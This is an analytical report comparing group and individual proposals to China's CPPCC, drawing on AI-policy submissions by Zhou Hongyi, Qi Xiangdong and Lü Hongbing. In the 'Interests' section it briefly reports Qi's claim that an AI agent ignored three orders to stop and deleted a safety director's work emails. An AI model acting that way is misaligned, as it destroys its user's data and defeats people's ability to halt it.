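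## How group proposals differ from members' own proposals

Almost the only difference the rules guarantee is that a group proposal commits a whole organisation, while a member proposal commits only the people who sign it. The documents on AI give only patchy evidence that a party's proposals are better researched, more specific or less self-interested than a member's.

### Name and authority

Under Guizhou's rules, which draw on the national ones, a party or people's organisation must put its name and official seal on a proposal it submits. Members sign as individuals and may recruit co-signers, but extra signatures don't turn a member's proposal into a group proposal. *以协商实现治理* (Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie, 陈周旺、赵文杰, 2021), a study of proposals on the Shanghai CPPCC's website, lists a waste-sorting proposal that had 14 signatories and still counted as a member proposal.

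A group's seal on a proposal can bring it more attention from officials. In Guizhou, the head of the provincial Communist Party committee supervises some priority proposals, and the CPPCC nominates proposals for this supervision only from those submitted by parties and organisations. Members' own proposals can become priorities by other routes.

Members' own proposals don't have to agree with one another. In March 2025 Li Jinghong, a professor at Tsinghua University, planned to propose an AI promotion law. Lü Hongbing, a lawyer, thought legislation would take too long and planned to suggest administrative regulations instead, according to Global Times' *Multiple lawmakers, political advisors focus on AI-related topics* (2025). A party has to settle on one position, and the Revolutionary Committee's 2026 speech combined the two approaches by asking for a law and quicker supplementary rules.

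### What Zhou, Qi and Lü asked for

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Group, presented a "six forces" model for China's AI industry in March 2026. The forces are electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity, as Ma (2026) reported in *Framework for AI expansion mooted*. Zhou wanted government departments to take the lead in building public platforms on which smaller companies could develop AI agents cheaply. He also wanted support for companies that know both security and AI to develop "security agents" that would handle vulnerabilities and trace attacks in critical infrastructure and industrial networks.

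The version of Ma's article on the CPPCC's English website mixes these requests with Zhou's comments on the industry. It gives no proposal title or number, so it is unclear how much of the plan Zhou formally submitted. Zhou also discussed the AI industry in a CGTN interview, *CPPCC member Zhou Hongyi* (2026), but those remarks are not a proposal.

Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, made proposals in 2025 on AI security and the software industry. China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025) summarises his AI proposal in one sentence, as a call for better security through technology, policy and wider application.

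A year later Qi described his submissions himself, in a signed contribution to *打造智能经济新形态，激发全域性增长潜力* (2026) on the news site Huanqiu. He had brought two to the session, one of them on upgrading network security for AI. It has four parts:

- security and supervision along the whole chain of AI use
- protection of digital assets
- control of identities and permissions
- the ability to counter threats

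Qi calls these submissions *jianyi* (建议, "suggestions"). The word formally means a submission by a legislative deputy, but it also appears in the titles of many CPPCC proposals. He probably means formal proposals, since he says he brought them to the session.

He went further in an interview with Lu Mengqi (卢, 2026), *为AI预设“安全护栏”非常有必要*, calling for "guardrails" throughout an AI system's life, clear limits and responsibilities, and the use of AI to defend against AI attacks. He also recommended dedicated protection for robots, because an attacker could poison their data, exploit software flaws or hijack their signals at close range. The interview does not link these ideas to a proposal.

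Lü's planned proposal is known only in outline, from an interview during the 2025 session, Global Times' *It's imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025). Lü wanted the State Council to regulate generative AI quickly, without waiting for a general AI law. The regulations would set out the duties of developers, service providers, users, regulators and the public, with "socialist core values" at their centre. Developers would have to filter their training data, remove inappropriate content from existing models by erasing data or retraining, and have people check flagged material.

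### Preparation

CPPCC members may help draft group proposals as well as their own. One example is a proposal on computing power from the Shanghai committee of the China National Democratic Construction Association. In *夯实人工智能产业基础*, Fan Jie and colleagues (范洁, 2025) quote Xu Ximing, a member of Shanghai's CPPCC committee, as one of the proposal's drafters.

Members can also do serious research for their own proposals. Qi told China Daily that he never makes a suggestion without first visiting the people it concerns, and he has travelled with the Federation to hear private companies' problems. His company had detected many attacks on the AI developer DeepSeek, which gave him evidence that a party committee might not have. Lü drew on legal cases, including one in which a family asked whether a former employer's AI-generated videos of a dead relative violated the relative's rights. Unlike a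 group proposal, a member's proposal does not go through a final stage of approval by an organisation's leadership.

Chen and Zhao's figures offer a rough test of whether the extra stage improves quality. They note that members submitted 68 per cent of the proposals on the Shanghai website from 2012 to 2020 but only 57 per cent of the "outstanding" ones, and conclude that members' proposals are weaker than their number suggests. But the outstanding proposals all date from 2015 to 2017. Their yearly figures allow a comparison within those three years:

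| Submitter | All published proposals, 2015–2017 | Outstanding proposals, 2015–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 300 (50%) | 109 (57%) |
| Democratic parties | 174 (29%) | 34 (18%) |
| People's organisations | 73 (12%) | 21 (11%) |
| CPPCC special committees and other sectors | 50 (8%) | 28 (15%) |
| Total with a known submitter | 597 | 192 |

On this comparison, members do better than their share and the parties do worse. This removes the study's main evidence that members' proposals are weaker, but it doesn't show that party proposals are poor. The website carries every outstanding proposal from those years but only a selection of the others, and the study doesn't explain how the CPPCC chose that selection. The figures also cover every subject, not just AI.

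### Specificity

Under Guizhou's rules, every proposal, whoever submits it, must deal with one matter and contain facts, analysis and concrete suggestions. The CPPCC can refuse to file a proposal that has no substance.

Both the group texts on AI and the members' own vary widely in detail. The Shaanxi digest includes the Revolutionary Committee's limits on AI agents' permissions, which an official could fairly easily turn into a rule. Qi's 2026 submission addresses some of the same issues, but his own summary gives "identity authorisation" only as a heading. The Construction Association's computing proposal is closer to Qi's level of detail. It describes badly distributed data centres, high costs and rising energy use, then recommends work on infrastructure, sharing, cooperation within the Yangtze Delta and security supervision.

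Lü's proposal on copyright was more definite than that of his party, the China Association for Promoting Democracy, which left open whether developers always need permission to train on a work. He told Global Times that getting permission for every dataset would be impractical, and that developers should instead pay royalties when they use works commercially. He did not give a rate or explain how developers would find the copyright owners.

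There is no good basis for a general claim that either group proposals or members' own proposals are more specific. These comparisons set a printed statement against an author's summary, and a shortened speech against an interview, and a full proposal could be much more detailed than any of them. Praise from the departments that handle proposals doesn't separate the two kinds either. In *对市政协十四届一次会议第0098号提案的答复* (2023), Shanghai's science commission told the Construction Association that its ideas on AI drug development were highly targeted. The city's agriculture commission used much the same phrase to an individual member, Zhou Wuzhong, in its reply on AI in farming, *对市政协十四届四次会议第0175号提案的答复* (2026).

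### Interests

Zhou and Qi both run companies that sell security products, and both asked for policies that would increase demand for those products. Zhou asked for support for companies with expertise in security and AI, which describes 360. In his article, Qi recommended a security upgrade and then praised Qi-Anxin's security robot. He told Lu in an interview that the company's operations platform judged threats with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Qi was also a founder of 360, so two of the best-known CPPCC members who speak on AI security come from the same part of the industry.

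Guizhou won't file a proposal that promotes a particular product. If the National Committee applies a similar test, Zhou and Qi could easily pass it by asking for a type of product without naming their own.

Their commercial interest justifies checking their claims but not dismissing them. Qi says the AI agent OpenClaw ignored three orders to stop and deleted all of a Meta safety director's work emails. The Shaanxi branch of the Revolutionary Committee, which doesn't sell security software, also wanted limits on what agents can do. A commercial motive is more likely to show in the remedies they propose. Limiting an agent's permissions may cost little, while buying another company's agent to monitor it creates a market for monitoring products.

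Not every executive asked for something that would obviously help their own firm. Wang Jing, a CPPCC member who heads the technology company Newland, told Lu that appraisals of AI researchers should consider ethics and risk control. Lü has less to gain than Zhou or Qi, though new regulations tend to bring work to law firms, including Grandall, where he is a partner.

The same question applies more directly to the Federation, because its job is to represent private business. It has to find a position that many companies can accept, both those that sell AI and those that buy it. That should make it harder for one company to write a request around its own product, but easier for business as a whole to ask for subsidies or lighter rules. Among its local requests, the backup for AI heating systems in Shaanxi would protect building owners at some cost to suppliers, while the industrial planning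 in Shantou would mainly help manufacturers.

The Federation's leaders also have companies of their own. Huanqiu identifies Qi as a vice-chair of the Federation, a CPPCC member and the chairman of Qi-Anxin. As vice-chair, he may be able to influence the Federation's proposals on AI security, but there is no public evidence that he has done so.

The parties have interests too, mostly professional ones. In Chen and Zhao's sample, 11 per cent of party proposals concerned health, compared with 6 per cent of members' proposals. Science and law also made up a larger share of party proposals. This fits their recruitment of doctors, scientists and lawyers, who may know a field well and also want more money or authority for it. The study does not report the Federation's proposals separately.

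### Press attention

Reporters seem to prefer individuals. A well-known founder can give a quotation on the spot, but a party has to find somebody to speak for it. Ma's article came with a photograph of Zhou answering questions at the Great Hall of the People, and CGTN interviewed him the same day. The Global Times preview of AI topics in 2025 names three CPPCC members and four deputies to the legislature, but no party or Federation proposal. The opening page of China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025) also relies on individuals, including Zhang Yi, a lawyer and CPPCC member.

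These examples don't prove that the press neglects group proposals. The parties and the Federation account for only about 7 per cent of the proposals filed nationally, so a reporter who picked three at random would usually miss them. Local newspapers may also behave differently. Fan and colleagues began their account of AI at Shanghai's 2025 session with the Construction Association's proposal before turning to Xu. A fair test would compare how much coverage each kind of proposal receives relative to the number submitted.

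### Working out who submitted a proposal

Proposals are misattributed mainly because one person can hold several positions. Many CPPCC members belong to a democratic party, and some hold office in it. When a reporter introduces a speaker by party title, readers can easily assume that the party submitted the proposal. Conversely, a reader who remembers only the quotation from Xu might credit him personally with the Construction Association's proposal on computing power.

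In 2026 Ye Qiang suggested pilot programmes that would use AI to improve diagnosis and widen access to health care in Shanghai. Shanghai Daily's *AI integration, governance top list of deputies' priorities* (2026) identifies Ye as a vice-chair of the Shanghai committee of the Chinese Peasants' and Workers' Democratic Party, but doesn't name a submitter or give a proposal number. It is therefore unclear whether Ye submitted the idea personally, presented a proposal from the party, or only made a remark at the session.

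The subject doesn't show whether the suggestion was the party's or Ye's own, because medical AI would suit both a party of doctors and one of its leaders. The article's wording is also loose, since its headline refers to "deputies", the usual term for legislators, while the text is about political advisers. The safe description is "a suggestion by Ye", with the party office given as background.

When it is unclear whether a group or its members made a proposal, the best place to check is the formal record, starting with the named submitter. On the CPPCC's English website, China Daily's *Proposal to add provisions on "multi-party cooperation and political consultation system"* (2020) reproduces a record from 1993. The record lists two members as the proposers, including Wang Hongchang, although the subject, writing the parties' role into the constitution, might suggest that a party made the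 proposal.

The record also gives the proposal's number, 0123, and its session, which is needed because a number identifies a proposal only within its session. The number doesn't indicate whether a proposal came from a group or a member, since Shanghai uses the same four-digit format for group proposals, such as 0098 and 0104, and for Zhou Wuzhong's member proposal, 0175.

If the department has published its reply, the first line usually shows whether the proposal came from a group or a member. Shanghai's science commission addressed its reply on proposal 0104 to the Jiusan Society's Shanghai committee and used the plural "you" (你们). The agriculture commission addressed a reply to "Member Zhou Wuzhong" (周武忠委员) and used the polite singular (您). A reply to a legislator would have "deputy" (代表) after the name.

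A reply may not be addressed to everyone who submitted the proposal. In Guizhou, the reply to a proposal with several signatories goes only to the first, and when the CPPCC merges proposals, the first proposer of each becomes a first proposer of the merged text. Chen and Zhao also found proposals that a party and individual members had submitted jointly. In those cases the full list of submitters matters more than the addressee.
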